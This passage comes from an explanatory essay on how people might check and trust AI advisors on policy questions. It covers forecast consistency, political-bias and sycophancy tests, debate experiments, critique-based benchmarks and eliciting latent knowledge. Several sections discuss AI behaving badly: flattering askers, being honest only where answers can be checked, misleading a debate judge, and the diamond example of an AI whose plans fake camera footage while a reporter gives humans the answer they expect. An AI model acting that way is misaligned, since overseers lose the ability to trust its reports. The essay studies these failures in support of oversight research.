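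They compared these violations with Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with worse violations also had worse Brier scores:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
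| Errors on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well. The ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than a test of college-level knowledge did, which suggests that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because stronger models generally do better on tests. The researchers acknowledge this and note that they tested a limited range of forecasters.

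Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in newer models. They gave 15 models the recent daily returns of unnamed stocks and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They calculated the largest profit per unit staked that anyone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In the tax example this profit is 0.05, because two tickets that pay 1 each count as two units. Among the 15 models, it ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models had finished training after the dates in question, so hindsight may have affected their accuracy.

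The same test works on forecasts that nobody can score for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on a single day ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit rose from 0.002 to 0.008, which means the long-range answers contradicted one another more. This doesn't show how accurate they were. The correlations between consistency and accuracy all come from questions that resolved soon, so they don't show that the most consistent model forecasts the distant future best.

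The evidence on whether current models still fail such tests is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) calls the logical consistency of most models reliable and largely mature, at least for structures such as mutually exclusive outcomes. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, also found that seven recent models passed simple checks almost everywhere, but they had more trouble when they had to infer a hidden fact.

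In one of Potash's tasks, a model reads a source's past reports and estimates whether the source is careful. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also says that the source's latest claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 40% chance if not. The claim's overall chance must then be

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

A model that answers 60% when asked directly contradicts its other answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 1.5 percentage points on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

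Potash's puzzles have exact answers, so he could also check whether inconsistent answers tend to be wrong. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). This would help a minister decide which of an advisor's answers to doubt. Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic, since two answers that should agree can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart.

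### Making forecasts consistent

Removing inconsistency doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more accurate, even though inconsistency shows that some of them are wrong. Paleka and colleagues used a program to put related questions to a model and adjust its forecasts to make them more consistent. This worked on the checks the program targeted, but it didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

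*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) had more success. The researchers started with a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web search to answer ForecastBench questions. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, and the forecaster answered them all. The researchers had also trained a smaller model, which read the reasoning behind every answer and then revised the probabilities.

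| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten independent forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model that revises the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every violation but made the forecasts worse. When the researchers hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Contradictions seem most useful as a prompt to look at the evidence again. The trained model also learned from the outcomes of past questions, so consistency may not explain all of its gain.

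How strongly a model's consistency counts as evidence therefore depends on how the model became consistent. Andrews's review *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its consistency violations, although nobody had trained it to be consistent. That is a better sign than a lack of violations in a model whose developer trained it on the checks.

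### Reversing the politics of a question

A model could pass all of these checks and still favour one party. To test for this, evaluators ask about the same topic from opposite political directions and compare the responses.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". On immigration, for instance, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one claims that the country is being invaded. Another OpenAI model graded the responses for five faults:

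- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The grader combined these into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The company reports little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and says charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3.

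OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is weak evidence about political advice, because most conversations aren't political. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased without exceeding the estimate.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested several companies' models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to defend a Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend a Republican one. A model counts as even-handed on a pair if both responses are similarly helpful and detailed and offer similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which ask for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such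 instructions. Anthropic found that these instructions can appreciably affect results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect their absence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But AI graders can agree because they share a slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content.

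### Asking people from both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge political slant instead. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared responses from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' responses as leaning left.

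People rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Google also came first in Anthropic's test. The ratings of OpenAI's models seem to conflict with the company's report that they are nearly objective, but people rated the models months before GPT-5 came out. They also judged how answers came across, whereas OpenAI's grader checked for a list of faults that the company had chosen. Telling the models to be neutral made their responses seem less slanted, so the same model may pass or fail depending on how a company deploys it.

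The result also depends on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer survey questions as if they were American voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale, although models had looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges.

Small choices in the design can have a large effect. In 2026 the Washington Post reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 43.3% of its answers. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes an attempt to repeat the test, which first produced a similar figure and then very different ones as the conditions changed:

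| Conditions | Claude's answers with only left-wing arguments |
|---|---|
| Close to the newspaper's test | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 16.7% |
| No standing instructions either | 9.3% |
| No fringe questions either | 0% |

A tight word limit may leave room for only one side of an argument. ChatGPT still leaned slightly left under the replication's fairer conditions. Even so, the replication makes a single percentage for "bias" hard to interpret unless the evaluators also publish their instructions and questions.

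### Why balance is not accuracy

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that the most neutral response is the one with the highest approval among those that opposing groups approve of equally. This definition doesn't require a perfectly neutral text. It suits an advisor meant to keep both sides listening, but both sides can approve equally of a false answer.

An advisor's political balance doesn't show whether it is accurate. Suppose one party says that a tax will raise 10 billion dollars, the other says 2 billion, and it raises 9 billion. An advisor that predicted 6 billion was midway between the parties but a third too low. Suppose also that the first party is right in 70 of 100 factual disputes. An advisor that knew every answer would side with that party 70% of the time and could look heavily biased. An advisor that always gave each party a 50% chance of being right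 would look fair, but its answers would be no help in deciding which party to believe.

Anthropic says Claude should be accurate and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But a model scores higher on Anthropic's even-handedness measure when it gives similarly strong evidence for both sides. When the real evidence is lopsided, a model can do this only by inflating the weaker case or leaving out some of the stronger one.

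Balance is a better standard for value judgements than for factual estimates. In the vaccine decision, an advisor has good reason to present several views on how much tax money a society should give up to prevent a death, but not to take the midpoint of two parties' estimates of when the vaccine will arrive. The topics in the American study mostly involve trade-offs between values, according to its abstract, so its results are more relevant to value judgements.

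For factual questions, evaluators could look for slant in a model's errors. They would take forecasts whose outcomes are known and sort them by which party would welcome the event. Suppose the model gives a set of events a 70% chance each. If the events that please one party happen 60% of the time and those that please the other happen 80% of the time, its forecasts are slanted towards the first party. This test needs an answer key, but it doesn't penalise a model for agreeing with whichever party is right.

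### Flattery

An advisor with no political leaning may still tell each person what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when an answer shifts towards the asker's stated views, even though those views provide no evidence about the question. Training could encourage this, because developers often reward responses that human raters like, and raters may like agreement.

To measure sycophancy, a tester holds the question fixed and changes only the asker. Suppose a model puts the chance that a minimum-wage rise will reduce employment at 65% when the asker opposes the rise and 45% when the asker supports it. The tester can measure this 20-point shift without knowing the true effect. The shift is also a consistency failure, because if the model traded at its stated probabilities, someone could pay $0.45 in one conversation for a bet that returns $1 if the rise reduces employment, then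 sell it back for $0.65 in the other.

To test for flattery, testers have to use askers who give opinions without showing any relevant knowledge or evidence, because an advisor should change its answer for a labour economist with new data. They also need a control for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards any number in view.

Andrews and Sarkar's experiments come close to this design. They inserted a note from the asker before some questions to GPT-OSS-120B. In one note, the asker claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. In another, the asker claimed to feel really optimistic. These two notes increased inconsistency the most. Suppose the model would normally give an event 40% and its opposite 60%. If the asker's guess moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 70%, the answers become 46% and 62%, which add up to 108%.

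A note that the asker's phone battery was at 70% also increased inconsistency significantly, so some of the effect of the 70% guess is probably anchoring. The guess had a larger effect, which fits with the model also deferring to the asker, but the researchers measured inconsistency and not how far each answer moved. Their result also comes from a single model, released in August 2025.

OpenAI's evaluation includes a more direct measure. One of the five faults it tests for is language that mirrors and amplifies the user's political stance, which was among the three most common forms of bias found. GPT-5 did better on this than earlier models. But the grader assessed the wording of responses, so the result doesn't show whether users with different politics would get different probabilities.

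Anthropic's paired-request test can miss flattery. A model that eagerly agreed with a Democrat in one conversation and a Republican in the next would have helped both equally, so it could earn a perfect score for even-handedness. Shulman's proposal requires an advisor that gives both the same answer.

### Consistent, balanced and mistaken

A hypothetical AI advisor in early 2020 predicts, from the slow history of vaccine trials, that approval will take at least four years. It gives a 2% chance that a vaccine will be approved by December and a 98% chance that none will. It gives a 50% chance of mass vaccination by spring if a vaccine is approved, and a 1% chance that both will happen. These probabilities are consistent with each other. The advisor also gives the same 2% to both political parties and to a minister who hopes for a vaccine by Christmas. Because a vaccine was approved that December,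 the advisor's Brier score on the approval question is 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks. Using many different checks makes such tricks harder, but a false set of beliefs about the world will still pass them all if it is complete and coherent.

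Tests that reverse the politics of a question have a related weakness. They look for differences in how a model treats two sides, so they can miss an error that both sides share. In 2020, supporters and opponents of early spending on Covid vaccines could both have assumed, from an outdated record, that trials would be slow. A model that learned this assumption from their writing would give both sides the same wrong answer, and another company's model might have learned it too. A probe, which reads a model's internal activations, could find only what the model represents as true. The approval of a vaccine in December 2020 showed that the assumption was wrong, but many causal claims about policy are never tested in this way.

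## Carrying trust from checkable questions to uncheckable ones

No one can observe whether more money would have brought COVID-19 vaccines sooner. To trust an AI advisor on such a question, people have to reason from its success on checkable questions, which someone can answer without relying on the advisor. Similarly, archaeologists accepted radiocarbon dates for objects of unknown age after the method had given the right dates for objects of known age. That inference was reasonable because carbon-14 decays at the same rate in both.

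An AI advisor may not work equally well on both kinds of question, so the inference needs two assumptions. One is that both kinds call on the same abilities. This is doubtful, because what makes a question uncheckable often makes it hard as well: the effects take decades, the data are scarce, or the question is about what would have happened otherwise. An advisor with an excellent record on approval dates may know little about what limits a vaccine factory's output. Even among questions with known answers, Zhou and colleagues were less accurate at predicting which ones a model would get right when the benchmark was unfamiliar.

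The other assumption is that the advisor has the same motives on checkable and uncheckable questions. Developers can reward a model for being right when there is an outcome to compare its answer with. Otherwise they can only reward answers that raters find convincing, so training may make the model persuasive on uncheckable questions without making it accurate. Tests on checkable questions would not detect a model that was honest only when someone could check its answers.

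Researchers can partly test the first assumption by treating checkable questions as if they were uncheckable. They give a person or a weaker AI a question too hard to answer alone, let a stronger AI help, and compare the result with an answer only the researchers have. If the procedure reliably leads to the right answer, that is some reason to use it when nobody has the answer.

### Testing rules of reasoning

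In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman starts with journalism. A newspaper can mislead readers without printing a false sentence, for instance by reporting one offence after another by members of the same group. People will disagree about whether such an article is fair, but researchers can ask its readers questions with clear answers, such as how much wheat Iowa produces according to government statistics. If articles of a certain kind leave readers with false beliefs on such questions, that counts against the articles, whatever anyone thinks of their politics.

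Researchers could test an advisor's briefing on vaccine spending in the same way, by asking readers how long earlier trials took and what they cost. A briefing could pass this test and still mislead, because a reader can have all the figures right and draw the wrong conclusion about what more money would do.

Shulman then turns to constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. The developers write rules in ordinary language, such as that the model should choose the less offensive of two responses, and an AI judges which response follows the rule better. He suggests that the same approach could work for any rule that people can put into words, provided that developers have solved the other problems of making AI do what they intend. This opens a way to test general rules of reasoning before anyone applies them to a dispute:

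1. Choose a few rules, such as "start from how often similar things have happened" or "give less weight to a source that gains if you believe it".
2. Have a model answer many questions with known answers, with and without each rule, and compare the Brier scores.
3. Train other models to argue for false answers while obeying the rules, and repair or drop any rule that they can exploit.
4. Apply the remaining rules to the contested question.

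The list of rules should be short because a long one makes it easy to succeed by luck. Twenty rules that testers can switch on or off give more than a million combinations, and the best of these would probably score well on past questions even if none of the rules helped. Three rules give only eight, and rival parties can easily read all three rules before agreeing to them.

The misleading models are included because a rule may work only when a model aims to be accurate. For example, a model that aims to discourage spending could follow a rule to cite only published figures, yet choose only those from the slowest vaccine trials.

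Even rules that pass both tests can fail in unusual cases. For example, the expectation that vaccine trials would be slow proved wrong in 2020. Testers could include more questions where familiar patterns had broken down, but they would need to know in advance which kinds of breakdown to look for.

### How debate works

Debate makes the attempt to mislead part of the procedure itself. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a typical version:

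1. Two AI debaters receive a claim. One has to argue that it is true and the other that it is false.
2. Each presents its case and attacks the other's.
3. The judge, a person or a weaker AI, asks questions.
4. After several rounds, the judge decides who is right.

Debate depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. A debater who denies that money would speed up vaccine production may have to claim that every suitable factory is already busy. The opponent only has to name one idle factory, and the judge can check that without understanding the whole industry. Debate fails if a skilled liar can avoid making such claims or hide them among details.

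Experiments before 2025 gave the idea some support. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions. When a single advisor argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges became less accurate as the advisor became more capable. But these experiments didn't test how judges behave when they have strong opinions, as many people do on public questions.

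Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Participants first gave their own verdict. They then either watched and questioned two debaters for three rounds, or talked to a single advisor whose side the researchers had picked at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all these parts and had relevant sources to cite. Each condition had 448 sessions. The table shows how often participants were right before and after:

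| Participants | Debate | Single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, an encouraging sign that it can work across a political divide. Its advantage over the single advisor was 15.2 points among mainstream participants and 4.7 points among sceptics, but the 4.7-point advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The study also doesn't establish that the advantage differs between the groups (p = 0.13).

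Participants' confidence improved less than the percentages suggest. After a debate, their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. After talking to the single advisor, the score was 0.335, much worse.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models act as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them. These imitation participants agreed with the real ones on only about two-thirds of verdicts, so the higher figure doesn't show that real people would do as well. The researchers used only AI judges when they extended the test to claims about climate change, so that part of the study doesn't directly show how people who disagree about climate policy would respond to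 a debate.

All these claims had an expert verdict, and a judge who disagreed with it counted as wrong. The experiment could therefore show that debate leads laypeople towards what experts believe, but not that it can lead them to a better answer than the experts'.

### Would copying the AI work as well?

Comparing debate with an advisor that is right only half the time is a weak test of debate. A minister would more likely consult an AI that gives its own best answer and is usually right. She could simply accept its answers, so any procedure for checking the AI needs to do better than that.

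*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this position. The researchers gave 192 participants two-option questions that require specialist knowledge. An early version of GPT-4 had answered 75% of these correctly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Some talked with the model straight away. Others first read its arguments for both answers, which the researchers hoped would make them less inclined to look only for evidence that the model was right.

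Reading both sides helped people when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a loss a third as large on the rest would have cancelled the gain. In a second study, people researched the model's long answers online, and some also had a plan the model had written for checking its claims. People with and without the plan became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

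This research tested simpler procedures than a full debate, but the difficulty applies to any form of checking. Suppose that an AI is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions. A judge rejects its wrong answers with probability *c* and its correct answers with probability *w*. The judge's accuracy is then

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

Someone who always copies the AI has an accuracy of *a*. The judge does better only if

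$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a human judge to add anything. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one to improve on it. The judge must be more than 19 times as likely if the AI is right 95% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time.

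In the COVID-19 experiment, participants with a single advisor ended up rejecting its position in about 37% of sessions when it was wrong and 16% when it was right (calculated by combining the published figures). At those rates, a ratio of 2.3, participants would be more accurate than someone who always copied the advisor only if the advisor was right less than about 70% of the time. This threshold is rough, because people might reject less if they knew that the advisor was usually right. Debate produced 70.1% accuracy, so copying an advisor that was right 75% of the time would have been better. Debate fell short of this partly because assigning sides hides which answer the AI would have chosen.

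Earlier successes may also be partly due to people copying the model's answers. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone, and the researchers suggested that careful cross-examination had helped. When Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data, they found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants could have done well by answering what they already knew and copying the model on the rest, a strategy that beats the model alone only while people know things it doesn't.

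However, a minister who copies the AI's answers can rely on a 75% success rate only if someone has measured it on similar questions. On an uncheckable question nobody knows *a*, and it could be very low if the AI has a motive to mislead. Debate may reduce accuracy somewhat with an honest advisor but prevent a disaster with a deceptive one. To know whether debate gives this protection, researchers have to test it with AI systems that are trying to deceive the judge.

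### Debates between newer models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested a gentler kind of debate on newer models. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a problem in logic, programming or mathematics. Another copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same judge hearing only from the proposer:

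| Task | Strong model / judge | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |
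| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |

Five of the eight gains are statistically significant. In at least one case the judge also did much better than it would have by copying. The larger Qwen model's programs were correct 73.7% of the time, and the published figures imply that the judge was right about 88% of the time with a critic and 80% without one. Programs are unusually easy to check, because a single failed test case proves a program wrong.

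It is less clear that the judges weighed the arguments. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop may be because critics make mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues themselves think the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic. If so, most of the benefit comes from having a strong model take a second look, and one could adopt the critic's verdict without a judge.

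Rebuttals made little difference either, as judges did about as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Yet the argument for debate relies on questioning to expose false claims. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was closer to grading with extra steps than to debate, since nobody had to defend a falsehood. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate protects a judge from an AI that tries to mislead it. The proposer, critic and judge also came from the same family of models in every test, so they may have shared blind spots.

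### Answers that survive criticism

In debate experiments, the researchers have an answer key, even though the judge doesn't. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a way to test models without one. Their method is meant for a time when people can no longer write hard enough questions, establish the answers or follow a complete solution. A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step doesn't follow from the step before. They call the evidence for such an error a witness, which might be a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction.

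An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a witness that stands up to checking. The procedure has three stages:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. Every other model in the pool looks for errors, and one confirmed error in the answer, or a flaw in the question, is enough to discard the question.
2. Another model answers the question. The model that wrote it either accepts this answer or points out a specific error.
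3. A panel of AI judges rules on the alleged error. If they disagree, people decide.

Marro and colleagues then rank the models with a formula similar to those that rank chess players. The probability that a model answers a question successfully is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \theta)}}$$

where *β* is the strength of the answering model and *θ* is the difficulty of the question. Both come from the results, so nobody has to judge difficulty in advance. If strength and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. If strength is one unit higher, it is about 73%.

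The researchers tested the method on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable, agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks, and changed little when weaker models replaced people as the final judges. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish strong mathematical models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that any particular answer is right. As Marro and colleagues put it, a confirmed witness shows that an answer is wrong, but if there is none, we know only that the answer survived scrutiny.

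Unlike the debate experiments, this test could reward an answer better than the experts' own. For example, a model could solve a problem that no mathematician had solved, and people would only need to understand the objections to its solution. An expert who disagreed with the solution would have to find an error in it.

The method only partly suits public questions, because many wrong answers to them contain no error that anyone can point to. Suppose an advisor's report concludes that an extra 10 billion dollars would have brought vaccines two months sooner. A critic could show that the report adds up its costs wrongly, misquotes a manufacturer or contradicts itself, and removing such errors would make it more trustworthy. But if the money would really have saved only two weeks, there might be no document or calculation that proves it, and a careful report with the wrong conclusion would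 survive criticism. It would also survive if every critic shared the mistaken assumption behind it.

### AI judges that follow experts' standards

When no one can point to a decisive error in an argument, people usually ask experts to judge its quality. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this, developed at the company Forum AI. The developers interview senior experts about actual AI responses, ask what led to each verdict, and turn the recurring patterns into written standards. Other experts then use the standards to label a set of responses, and the developers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels.

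Their first application is AI reporting of the news. The table shows how well two experts agreed with each other, and how well the AI judge matched the experts' final labels on responses that the developers had held back. An *α* of 0 is what chance would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1 on both measures, but the two columns aren't otherwise comparable:

| Judgement | Agreement between two experts (*α*) | AI judge's match with the experts' labels (F1) |
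|---|---|---|
| What type of source a response cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral response leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable agreement between experts, and agreement on political lean fell just below it. They have not yet validated their judge of factual accuracy, the judge that would matter most for an advisor on public questions.

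Two AI coding agents built judges of source quality without being given the experts' standards. In identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts, where 0 means chance, while the agents' judges scored 0.30 and 0.03. This shows that capable models don't arrive at these experts' standards unaided, but not that the standards are right, because the agents had never seen the experts' labels and their judges lost marks whenever they classified a source differently.

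An AI judge built in this way can't identify a better answer than the experts' own, because every departure from their labels counts as an error. It might still be more reliable than any one expert. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a long line of research, beginning with Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple rules often predicted better than professionals using unstructured judgement. Fatigue doesn't affect a rule, and the rule stays the same from one case to the next. But showing that the AI judge had improved on the experts would require comparing both with outcomes.

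The same paper cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's finding that experts develop reliable intuition when their subject has regular patterns and they get feedback on their judgements. This raises a problem for using AI judges on uncheckable questions. A doctor who diagnoses thousands of patients can learn from the results, but an economist never finds out what would have happened without a policy. Even an AI that reproduced her judgement perfectly would be reproducing a judgement that nobody had tested. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

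### What remains of the vaccine decision

In the decision to pay early for vaccines, predicting the approval date requires none of these methods, because a forecaster can build a track record on similar dates. The methods could help most with the causal claim about how much time the spending would save. Critics could remove factual errors from the case for spending, and tested rules could stop each side from choosing its evidence after seeing which conclusion it supports. A debate could identify the disputed assumption, such as how much spare capacity the factories had. The resulting estimate of the time saved would be better, but nobody could check it against the outcome.

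A rule of reasoning can earn trust by producing correct answers, but this doesn't work for the value judgement, because no one has a set of value questions with agreed answers on which to score the rule. Wiblin raises this problem when he asks Shulman what could provide the feedback on a question such as what is good. Debate could still show a minister that she is being inconsistent, for example if she pays two million dollars per life saved on the roads and refuses to pay half as much per life saved by vaccines, though it couldn't establish which figure she should change.

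Better facts can sometimes settle a decision even when people disagree about values. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending $40 billion brings vaccines a month sooner, which saves $30 billion of economic output and 20,000 lives. The net cost is $10 billion, or $500,000 per life. A minister who would pay $2 million to save a life and one who would pay $5 million disagree about values, but both should approve the spending. If one of them would pay only $300,000, they would disagree about the policy too. New evidence that the month would save 40,000 lives would lower the cost to $250,000 per life, and both should then approve. If Shulman is right that governments lost at least ten dollars for every dollar they saved by haggling, they didn't need to agree on the value of a life.

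Other parts of the decision can't be reduced to a price. Shulman thinks that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have brought vaccines months sooner. How many months they would save is a causal question, and answering it would not settle whether it is acceptable to infect volunteers for the benefit of others. When Forum AI's experts disagree deeply about a label, the company asks a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. A vote on challenge trials would record what the panel's members prefer, but no critic could point to an error by a citizen who weighed the risk to the volunteers differently.

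## Reading what a model takes to be true

Debate and criticism work with what an AI advisor writes, which may differ from its best estimate. Shulman proposes using interpretability to read that estimate from inside the network instead. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model represents internally, whether or not it appears in the model's answers.

A good model represents many people's views as well as its own estimate of what is true. To predict what people will write about vaccine spending, it has to represent what epidemiologists think, what each party's supporters want to hear and what the person asking probably believes. These views mostly agree on settled facts. Most people correctly believe that Tripoli is a city in Libya, so a method that detected only popular belief would still get this right. The same method could go wrong on disputed public questions,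 where people most need the model's own estimate.

### The human-simulator problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers, and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. Yet the AI could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation.

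Official statistics can mislead in the same way as the camera. Suppose a government hides some epidemic deaths, and hides more before elections. A model that predicts the official figures accurately probably represents the hiding, because the figures depend on it. But a minister who wants to know how many people are dying needs a way to get that information out of the model.

The obvious way is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the model's internal computations to answer questions in words. People would train it on simple cases in which they know what happened, and hope that it stays honest in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the model's representation of the situation into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who had seen the video would conclude,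 and gives that answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and visible | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber takes it and undetectably fakes the video | No | Yes |

The training examples all resemble the first two situations, because nobody can reliably label the third. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores in training. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose the labellers share a misconception that makes 20 of 1,000 labels wrong. A reporter that always gave the true answer would match 98% of the labels, while one that reproduced the labellers' beliefs would match all of them.

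Direct translation may also be hard to learn. The AI might represent what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "the diamond is in the vault". That translation is simple, because the reporter only has to find the points that contain the diamond. Translation would be harder if a minister asked about spare factory capacity and the model represented thousands of machines, contracts and deliveries. The Alignment Research Center's report, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

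Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They show that training on easy cases might produce a human simulator, but not that it will. They consider it unclear which reporter ordinary training would produce.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking an AI for an important insight and being told that all problems are the fault of their opponents. Tests for flattery could catch this. They would miss an AI that simulated the typical expert, because it would give everyone the same answer, even when experts are wrong.

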